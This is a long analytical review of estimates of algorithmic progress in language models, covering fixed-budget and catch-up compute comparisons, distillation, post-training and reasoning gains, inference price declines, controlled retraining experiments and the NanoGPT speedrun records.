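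The gains vary between budgets, and the largest gain is 16 times the smallest. They don't rise or fall consistently with the size of the budget, so they don't suggest that progress is faster or slower at larger scales. Much of the variation is probably noise, since there are so few models per line.

The table doesn't show whether the gains were constant from year to year. Each entry is the slope of one straight line, which averages over the period between the first model and the last, so an early jump followed by stagnation could produce the same entry as steady growth. It also means little that all 19 values are positive, because Ho and colleagues kept only models that beat their predecessors, which made a negative slope impossible. They consider this approach less reliable than their main one because it is so sensitive to the small number of models.

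Epoch AI made a simpler fixed-budget comparison of just two models, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Based on how the MMLU scores of non-reasoning GPT models rise with pretraining compute, the improvement is equivalent to increasing that compute 2x to 5x a year, or 32x to about 3,100x over five years.

Better methods in the later GPT models probably make that range too low, but two other factors may make it too high. MMLU appeared in September 2020, after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, so only the newer model's developers could prepare for the benchmark. They may also have used larger models to train their model.

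### Matching old results with less compute

Ho and colleagues also ran the analysis with capability held fixed instead of compute. They divided models into capability bands 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each band, and fitted a line through the later models that needed less compute than any before them. Ten bands had enough data, with 6 to 12 models each. Across these bands, the compute required fell by 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x.

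MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, applies almost the same method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he identified the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line to the logarithms of these models' compute over time to find how much the compute needed fell each year.

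| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Period | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16x |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70x |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11x |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26x |
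| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16x |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2x |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11x |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6x |

Scher combined these in two ways. The median is 16x a year. A weighted average of the logarithms gives 57x, which he rounds to 60x. He chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to scores of 50 or more. His overall guess for recent years and the year ahead is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. This is lower than the weighted average because he also took earlier studies into account.

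The 30,000x row greatly raises the weighted average, which would be about 25x without it. Such large numbers arise when models of similar ability but very different training compute are released close together. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that is a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, per year. The gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies, and nobody's methods improved at anything like that rate. In the row for a score of 45, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and used far less compute. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, among them Grok 4, one row reached a factor of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ per year.

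Scher checked how much his results depended on individual models by leaving them out one at a time. The extreme row stayed above 3,000x whichever model he removed. For a score of 10, where only three models set records, the result ranged from 1.2x to ten million x. When he dropped both Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, both of which many people consider inefficient for their size, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x.

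The rows that cover more than two years are less vulnerable to this problem, and they give 9x, 11x and 16x. But they start from GPT-4, which was not the first model to reach the lowest scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 8.3 a few months earlier, but it is missing because there is no public estimate of its compute. If it needed less compute than GPT-4, the 16x is too high.

Scher also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall roughly 40x a year. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it needs more compute to run. However, the two base models, which had not yet been trained to reason this way, were also very close in ability.

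All these figures describe catching up, as MIRI's title indicates. A later developer has advantages the first one lacked, including proof that the result is possible and, often, a stronger model to learn from. If the first developer wasted compute, the later developer's saving also includes that waste. A fast rate of catch-up therefore doesn't show how quickly the best models would improve if compute stayed the same. Scher makes this distinction himself, but he still prefers the method to the main estimate of Ho and colleagues because theirs depends on a k estimated from only twelve Llama models. That is a fair criticism of their multiplier, but using more models doesn't help much when a single pair can change a row's figure by orders of magnitude.

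### Separating compute, date and developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at a given time. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. They left out reasoning models, whose compute in use they could not measure. They converted each score p, corrected for guessing, into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line, and fitted

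log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. After controlling for compute and developer, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). The shared improvement in methods therefore had the same effect as increasing compute by 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5x. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, which gives a rate of roughly 3.5x a year.

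The formula gives each period its own effect, so progress can be uneven, and the estimates are uneven. The effect was already 0.702 in the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that methods became almost eight times as efficient between the first period and the second and then stopped improving. The standard errors are 0.18 and 0.13, so steady growth remains possible, but the data don't favour it.

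The size of the gain also depends on which models are included. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 122 models from ten major developers, the last period's effect was no longer statistically significant, and it converts to 2.2x. When they split those models at the median amount of compute, the same conversion gives 1.7x for the lower-compute half and 51x for the higher-compute half. Part of the reason is that β was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the higher, and a given improvement is worth more compute when adding compute improves performance less. With 61 models in each half, there is too little data to conclude that progress was faster at large scale, but these results make 7.5x look much less like a general rate.

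They also tested whether the effect of compute changed over time. A new method that raised β would save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs, instead of the same proportion at every scale. They let β differ between periods and estimated 0.64 in the first, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the difference between the first and third periods has a standard error of 0.19, which is compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of more than four-fifths. If the estimated rise were real, the compute multiplier of the newest methods would grow by about 1.8x with every tenfold increase in compute. The test therefore gives no reason to reject a constant proportion, but it could easily have missed an important change.

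Differences between models were larger than the shared progress. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With so much variation, a trend line through a few record-setting models is bound to include lucky or specialised ones. The 809 models are also not fully independent, because many share a base model. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 211 base models account for 770 entries.

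Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Their main comparison runs from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, to GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold, which alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, but Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that better methods supplied about half of the gain. The choice of endpoints explains some of this disagreement. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023, trained with far more compute than Llama 2, so starting from Llama 2 exaggerates how fast compute at the frontier grew. GPT-4.5's training compute is also an outside estimate. When Mertens and colleagues excluded models with such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the endpoint, and compute's contribution fell from 2.9 to 1.5 in log-odds, compared with 0.7 for shared progress.

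Below the frontier, better methods mattered much more. In January 2023 a major developer needed about 10²³·¹ FLOP to score 15% on MMLU-Pro. By the end of the 26-month period, 10²¹·⁴ was enough, a 50-fold reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. These reductions work out to about 6x and 63x a year, which happen to match Ho and colleagues' main estimate and Scher's weighted average, respectively. The two rates differ only because the second includes small developers' models.

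### Training towards benchmarks

In all of these studies, better preparation for the benchmarks can look like better methods. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they can choose training data that resembles those benchmarks. A new model's score then rises by more than its general ability, and the calculation counts the excess as a compute saving. This inflates the estimated rate of progress only if the practice has grown over time, which seems likely for benchmarks that did not exist when developers trained the older models.

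Ho and colleagues looked for this effect in their own data by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with ten on which none had, all from 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. At 0.3 units a year, though, 0.12 is about five months of progress on a fixed budget. The comparison would also miss preparation that helped on both groups, for instance if practice on one set of maths problems improved results on another.

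The estimates look most inflated in mathematics. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of 11x instead of 7.5x, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer widened from 41x to 186x. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. This training cut the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by orders of magnitude on MATH. If the method saved a fixed share of compute, the savings would be about the same on both benchmarks.

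*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found some acceleration in every measure except the one based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that recent training has not focused on such conditions, which could explain the steadier trend. If so, part of the acceleration in the other measures reflects what developers chose to focus on in training. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

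The choice of benchmarks affects Scher's results more than most, because the index he used tests 2023 models on the tasks of 2025. Several of its benchmarks require a model to use tools over many steps, which few developers trained models to do in 2023. He replies that people in 2026 will care about the tasks of 2026. Using current tasks is a reasonable way to predict how little compute someone could use to build a currently useful model, but it overstates how much less compute the old abilities need.

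In the Epoch AI newsletter that compares these estimates, the writer is only slightly more sceptical because of benchmark training, since models do generalise to some extent. The newsletter's best guess is 10x a year, higher than the 3x from perplexity mainly because it tries to include post-training. At a steady 10x a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The writer finds that hard to believe because the two models' algorithms "don't look that different", and suspects that much of the gain came from better data. Epoch AI's list of its own work on the subject, which runs to September 2026, contains no newer estimate of the yearly rate.

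## Compute that the usual count leaves out

The usual figure for a model's training compute covers a single training run. Two models with the same figure may differ greatly in total compute if one of them learned from the outputs of a much larger model or uses many times as much compute on each answer. Anyone who compares the two by this figure alone will credit better methods with results that came partly from the uncounted compute.

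### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example. The teacher was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters that fills in missing words. Given "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful" to complete, BERT assigns high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to "future", "story" and "world". The student learns more from each gap because the teacher supplies a probability for every word, while ordinary text supplies only one right answer. The main part of the student's training minimises −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ, where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to word i.

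DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and half as many layers as BERT, and its initial settings are copied from every second layer of BERT. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5. Sanh and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the training procedure. The score fell by 3.0 points without BERT's probabilities and by 3.7 with random initial settings, but by only 0.3 without the ordinary task of predicting the true missing word.

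According to an Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho, DistilBERT needed 3% of the compute that went into BERT. That is a saving of about 33x if BERT's training is left out. If it is included, the total is 1.03 times BERT's compute for a slightly worse model, so there is no saving. The fair figure depends on how many student models are distilled from the same teacher model. Ten students at 3% each would bring the total to 1.3 times BERT's compute, or 0.13 per student, a saving of about 8x.

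Even if BERT's compute isn't counted, 33x is too high for a compute multiplier, which compares the compute needed to reach the same result, because DistilBERT scored lower than BERT. On the same tests, the older model ELMo scored 68.7, DistilBERT 77.0 and BERT 79.5, so DistilBERT kept about 77% of BERT's improvement over ELMo. An ordinary model that only had to reach 77.0 would presumably have needed less compute than BERT did.

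The teacher also has to run during distillation. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training. A teacher with Nₜ parameters therefore adds Nₜ/(3Nₛ) times the student's own training compute, where Nₛ is the student's size. For DistilBERT this is 110/(3 × 66), or a bit over half. The same formula applies to synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. If a teacher 100 times the student's size generates all of the training text and the student trains on it once, generating the text takes about 33 times as much compute as the training, and the formula C = 6ND counts only the training.

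### Why distillation helps followers most

Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from detailed answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that Orca roughly matched ChatGPT with a tenth of the training compute. By their figures, GPT-4 used about 240 times as much compute as Orca. They point out that the technique "cannot be used to improve the largest existing models", because those models have no better model to imitate.

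Distillation is a problem for the idea of effective compute because it only saves compute, whereas an ordinary improvement lets a developer either save compute or get a better model from the same amount. In Ho's example, the largest training run in the field is 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation would let others reach the same capability with less compute, but it would not get anyone a more capable model out of 10²⁵ FLOP.

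The gap between leaders and followers fits this account. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with publicly available parameters have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its capability index. Some developers of these open models have far less compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation would explain why such companies stay close without taking the lead, but so would published research and staff moving between companies. Ho also notes Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation is not the whole reason Chinese developers keep up.

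The rule that a student cannot outperform its teacher has exceptions. A teacher need not be a larger model than its student, because it can produce better answers by spending longer on them. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, learned partly from a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on the older V2.5. Synthetic data can also contain information the teacher lacks if something independent checks it. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small model learned to solve programming puzzles from a larger model's solutions. Its score rose by 14 percentage points when it trained on unchecked solutions, and by 31 when a program had first run them and discarded the wrong ones. With a reliable check, a model can improve by learning from its own successes. That could advance the frontier, though the usual count also leaves out the compute used to generate the failed attempts.

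It is hard to say how much this uncounted compute inflates the published rates. Including distilled models slightly lowered Ho and colleagues' capability-index estimate, so openly distilled models don't explain why it is high, though undisclosed synthetic data might. MIRI's rates are more vulnerable to this inflation because they measure only catch-up progress.

### Post-training techniques up to 2023

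Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. They searched published results, and ran no experiments themselves, for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. They took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the multiplier. They also estimated the extra compute that the techniques require for training and for each answer.

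| Technique | Compute multiplier | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: use of a search engine, calculator and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought: examples that prompt the model to reason in writing | about 9 or more on several tests | none | up to 10x |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200x |
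| LATS: a program that makes the model try, test and revise | over 10 on coding | none | 80x |
| Orca: learning from a larger model | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |

Epoch AI summarises the review as finding that each technique usually gives a gain equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. Several of these gains come from using less compute in training and more in answering questions. With verification, a model of 6 billion parameters beat one of 175 billion that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The larger model also uses about 26 times as much compute per answer as the small model alone, but verification multiplies the small model's compute per answer by 200, to nearly eight times that of the larger model. This is worthwhile for someone with a few hard questions, but not for a service with millions of users.

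The highest multipliers in the review mean little because, as on ImageNet, a multiplier becomes huge when extra compute barely improves the score. On a hard maths test, fine-tuning on better scientific text, combined with a vote among many answers, had a multiplier of 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these fitted values implausible. The gain from chain of thought is probably overstated as well, because the largest model in that comparison had trained on too little data for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models.

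One also cannot multiply the gains together. Multiplying those from Toolformer (20x), chain of thought (9x) and verification (26x) would give almost 4,700x. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains fall well short of such products, though they had too little data to test this. In the coding system AlphaCode, six successive techniques together raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, about as much as using 6x more compute would.

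The review covers techniques tested on models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and developers adopted many of these techniques long ago. It measures the one-time gain from each technique and gives no annual rate of improvement.

### Reasoning models

The largest later change in post-training was the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1's performance. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's models, used it to find the compute that corresponded to o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The result was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions.

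They repeated this for two mathematics tests and for other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. They think these reasoning models took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they came from.

Most of the added compute was used to generate answers. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, Ho and Berg could attribute about half of the 10x gain to training and half to thinking longer. These are halves on a logarithmic scale, so each is a gain of about √10, or 3.2x. Without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens per answer as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. The full 10x gain therefore came with answers roughly 20 to 60 times as long as the predecessor's.

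These numbers are rough. OpenAI has not said which model o1 or o3 was built on, so the pairs are partly guesses. The fitted curve also attributes gains from better methods to compute, as in Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, so it understates the gain from reasoning. The gain also varies by subject. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, and little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics scores improved a lot, perhaps because a computer can check the answers during training.

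Some of the later models in the previous section's fixed-budget comparisons are reasoning models, which use far more compute per answer. Part of the rise in capability at a fixed training budget therefore comes from using more compute to run the models.

Reported training compute may also become less complete, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training. This omission mattered less when post-training added only a small amount to the total. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to a decision to expand post-training on a smaller model.

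### The price of running a model

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged, using archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. This accounts for long answers, which may make a reasoning model expensive per question even when it is cheap per token.

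They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time

so that β₂ gives the annual change in price at a fixed score. The main fits use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell by 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4x to 11.5x) and by 11.7x on a set of mathematics competition problems (5.3x to 25.9x). On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, it fell by 4.7x, but the interval of 0.7x to 32x is wide enough to include no decline.

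A price can fall because a company accepts a smaller profit. To reduce this effect, the researchers turned to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose providers compete on price. These became 4.6x and 4.7x cheaper a year on the first two benchmarks. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they took to be a 30% fall in cost each year. Since 4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2 and 4.7 × 0.7 ≈ 3.3, they attribute about 3x a year to algorithms. (The hardware source's title describes a gain of around 30% in performance per dollar, which is slightly different. Dividing by 1.3 gives about 3.6x.)

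The 3x figure depends heavily on which models are included. With all open-weight models, the same calculation gives 1.9x a year for mathematics and 0.85x for GPQA Diamond, which would mean that efficiency got worse. *The Price of Progress* defends the restriction on the grounds that developers often design models for other purposes, such as speed. That is reasonable, but the restriction also biases the result towards falling prices, because it drops expensive late models that earlier ones had already beaten and keeps expensive early models that later ones went on to beat.

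The price fell 31x a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7x a year among those with the lowest. Meanwhile, users moved to better models that write longer answers, so the typical cost of running these benchmarks stayed flat or rose.

None of these figures measures training compute. A developer who halves a model's size and triples its training text uses 1.5 times as much training compute (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), but each token costs half as much to produce. If the two models are equally good, the price of a given result has fallen even though achieving it took more training compute.

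### Whether distillation explains the price decline

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes accepts the 3x figure for running models and proposes that distillation is the main cause. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small ones, which reach scores that used to require a large model.

A reader commented on the essay that distillation should give small models a one-time gain when developers first adopt it, after which they should improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice distils an older Claude model into one with 100 billion parameters. Bob starts from a newer, better Claude model and gets the same scores with only 40 billion. Bob's model costs about 2.5 times less to run, although both used the same technique. The reader accepted this for students of a fixed size, but suggested that training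 on a teacher's written reasoning might count as a better algorithm rather than better data.

Byrnes's answer deals with the objection, because a constant technique can produce a continuing decline as long as the teachers keep improving. But he doesn't measure how much of the decline distillation explains. *The Price of Progress* mentions distillation only as one possible reason prices fell fastest for the best models, alongside designs that use just part of the network for each token. If Byrnes is right, much of the price decline depends on the growing training runs behind the teachers, so "algorithmic" describes it poorly.

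### Similar rates for different things

Byrnes compares three well-known estimates of how quickly compute requirements or costs halve: every 8 months in Ho and colleagues' perplexity study, every 6 months at Amodei's estimate of 4x a year, and every 7.5 months in *The Price of Progress*. The estimates measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean they confirm the same fact.

| Source | Figure | What it describes |
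|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, perplexity | 3x a year | Training compute for a fixed loss |
| Ho and colleagues, capability index | 6x a year | Training compute for a fixed capability, ignoring compute per answer |
| MIRI | 16x a year (median) | Training compute for followers to match a score, ignoring any teacher |
| Amodei | 4x a year | Cost of a fixed result, apparently including better chips |
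| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | 3x a year | Price of running a model at a fixed score, adjusted for hardware |
| Davidson and colleagues | 5x to 30x, once per technique | Pretraining compute that would give the same gain |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | 10x, once | Pretraining compute that would give the same gain |

Only the first three are annual rates for training compute. Another figure, 3x a year for post-training, is an informal estimate from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Ho notes that it came with no reasoning, so it adds little support. The 10x for reasoning models doesn't confirm his guess that software improves 10x a year either, because it was a single improvement and would have to recur every year to sustain that rate.

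Multiplying the rates of improvement for training and running a model would be just as wrong, because both rates can include the same gain. A method that reaches the same score with half the parameters and the same training text halves both the training compute and the compute needed to process each token when the model runs.

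## Experiments that retrain old and new methods with equal compute

Most of the estimates so far come from models that already existed. Their developers had chosen how much compute to use and often left some of it out of the published figure. A researcher can avoid both problems by retraining models with an old method and a new one, using the same compute budgets and scoring them on the same test. Because the researcher sets the budgets, Whitfill's objection to the statistical studies doesn't apply.

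Retraining is expensive, so these experiments are small. The largest budget in the main one below is 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of what the biggest training runs use. The experiments are also limited to published methods. Old methods are hard to test fairly, because retraining them with modern software makes them look better than they were, as Erdil and Besiroglu argued about the AlexNet comparison.

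In a 2026 newsletter reviewing the existing estimates, Anson Ho of Epoch AI wished for a larger-scale retraining experiment that also measured the gains from better data and post-training. Earlier work had held the data fixed. An experiment from September 2026 measured the gains from better data.

### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han (2026) self-published their results, without peer review, on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe (the network's design and training procedure) and one public dataset. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, which comes from far larger scrapes of the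 web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

The experiment went as follows.

1. Patel and Han set five training budgets: 10¹⁷, 3.16 × 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸, 3.16 × 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.
2. At each budget they trained models of several sizes, because a small model that reads more text costs as much as a large one that reads less. They kept the size with the lowest loss on text held back from the same dataset.
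3. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss would have been less noisy, but losses on different datasets aren't comparable.
4. They took the score that the older recipe or dataset reached at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer one reached it. The ratio of the two budgets is the compute multiplier.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a much larger gain than better recipes:

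| What changes between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Error range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0x | 1.51x | 1.45x to 1.57x |
| Model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x | 1.19x to 1.29x |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |

Patel and Han say that the gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from recipes (12.0 versus 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

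The error ranges are narrower than those in the earlier studies, but they cover only one standard deviation either way, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. Patel and Han also warn that the uncertainty in the recipe gains is larger than their error bars indicate. Each point on the scaling curves averages at least three training runs with different random starting points. They mainly tuned the peak learning rate, which controls how large an adjustment the training procedure makes at each step. They searched for the best rate at five combinations of model size and amount of data, then fitted a formula to cover the rest. OLMo-2 was an exception, because its developers had already published good settings for small models. The batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments) was the same for every recipe.

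### Why the two gains don't multiply to 44x

The combined gain is 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, with an error range of about 11x to 20x. This is much smaller than the 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44x, or 1.88x a year, expected if the two savings were independent. So a developer who already had the 2025 dataset would have gained surprisingly little from also adopting the 2025 recipe.

This seems to contradict another of Patel and Han's findings. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset, once each, and fitted

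score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

The formula explains 88% of the variation in the scores. They conclude that the gains are mostly independent, so a better recipe doesn't need a particular dataset to work. They note that 1.57x is not the product of the separate rates but don't explain the difference.

One possible explanation, which is not theirs, is that effects can add up in points without the compute savings multiplying. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises the score of a model with neither improvement by 5 points. A saving of 12.0x then adds 5 × log₁₀ 12.0 ≈ 5.4 points and a saving of 3.7x adds 2.8, so a model with both improvements is 8.2 points ahead if the effects add exactly. If its score also rises by 5 points per tenfold increase, that lead is equivalent to 10^(8.2/5) ≈ 44x as much compute, the product of the two savings. But if its score rises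 by 7 points, the same lead is equivalent to only 10^(8.2/7) ≈ 15x, because the better model loses more points with each cut in compute.

A steeper curve would not be strange, because benchmark scores follow an S-shape and the model with both improvements could well be on the steeper part. The formula may also fit badly for the newest recipe with the newest dataset, which is the combination that the combined figure depends on. A good fit across 49 combinations doesn't guarantee a good fit for that one, and the 12% of variation that the formula leaves unexplained includes noise and any real interaction.

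Whatever the reason, 15x is the figure to use for overall progress in this experiment, because it comes from comparing the 2019 combination directly with the 2025 one.

### An average rate with backward steps

The 1.57x is an average over six years, so it can't show whether progress was steady. The results for the years in between are more informative, and two of them show a decline.

The Pile, a later and much larger dataset than OpenWebText, did much worse. Patel and Han find this unsurprising because the Pile combines 22 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, and little of this helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger training runs, where the smaller dataset would run out. The other exception is the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model that came after GPT-2. It beat GPT-2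 at the four smaller budgets but did worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. It also had a lower loss on a separate collection of educational text, so the reversal may be noise in the benchmarks. The multipliers for both the Pile and NeoX depend on extrapolation.

A developer who got worse results with the Pile could have gone back to OpenWebText. The best available dataset would then have stayed the same for a while, and the whole 12.0x gain would have come from later datasets. That looks more like a pause followed by rapid gains than like a gain of 1.51x every year. But the timing depends heavily on which single dataset Patel and Han chose for each year, and they don't claim to have chosen the best. The experiment is decent evidence of the total gain at this scale but very weak evidence that the gain was exponential.

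### Why the rate is below 3x a year

Patel and Han compare their 1.57x with the usual estimate of 3x a year for pretraining and give several reasons for the gap. Some improvements may only help in larger training runs or with longer texts. Others, such as a change in Llama 3 that saves memory when the model runs, were not meant to reduce training compute. The experiment used GPT-2's tokenizer throughout, so it doesn't measure gains from better ways of dividing text into tokens. It also leaves out synthetic data, text that companies pay experts to write, and new sources in general, because most of the datasets are selections from the same public scrape of the web. Finally, testing on coding or problem-solving would have favored different data and given different numbers.

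The choice of model sizes probably also lowers the measured rate, though the paper doesn't list this effect. The experiments trained every recipe, including GPT-2's, with the best balance between parameters and training text. Developers in 2019 didn't know that balance, so the baseline already includes part of what the field learned later.

The large share for data may not hold at the frontier either. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain a lot from careful filtering because they have little capacity for useless text, while large models can absorb more of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a huge compute budget would have to repeat that text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

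The budgets were too small to test this. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which at 10¹⁹ FLOP means roughly 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText is big enough for that. With 100 times the compute, the model should train on 58 billion tokens, which would take more than six passes through OpenWebText.

As for recipes, Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of model research was to make very large training runs possible, by preventing failures such as unstable training or running out of memory. Small models rarely have these problems, so the 3.7x figure is a poor measure of how much the research helped large developers.

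No one seems to have independently repeated the experiment yet. The closest thing to a check comes from hobbyists and researchers who have been publicly retraining GPT-2 as cheaply as they can since 2024.

### The NanoGPT speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model may use about 124 million parameters and has to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They can change almost everything else. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

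The hardware must be held fixed because newer chips can speed up training without any improvement in methods. According to a copy of the competition's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, the first program took 90 minutes on eight A100 chips and 45 minutes on eight H100s, the next generation.

Training time can also fall because the program uses the chips better, without doing fewer operations. To separate the two effects, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate each record's training compute from its documentation. Fewer operations explained nearly all of the speedup, and everything else contributed about 1.1x. Gundlach notes that the first program's code was already highly optimised, so there was little left to gain. In the competition's track for a medium-sized model, the gap between the reductions in time and operations was larger.

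The speedrun records haven't fallen at a steady exponential rate over calendar time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed close to that until July, then fell again.

| Period | Record time | Speedup | Rate if it had lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 to about 3 minutes | 15x | nearly 60x |
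| January to July 2025 | about 3 minutes | almost none | about 1x |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | about 3 to 1.43 minutes | 2.1x | about 3x |

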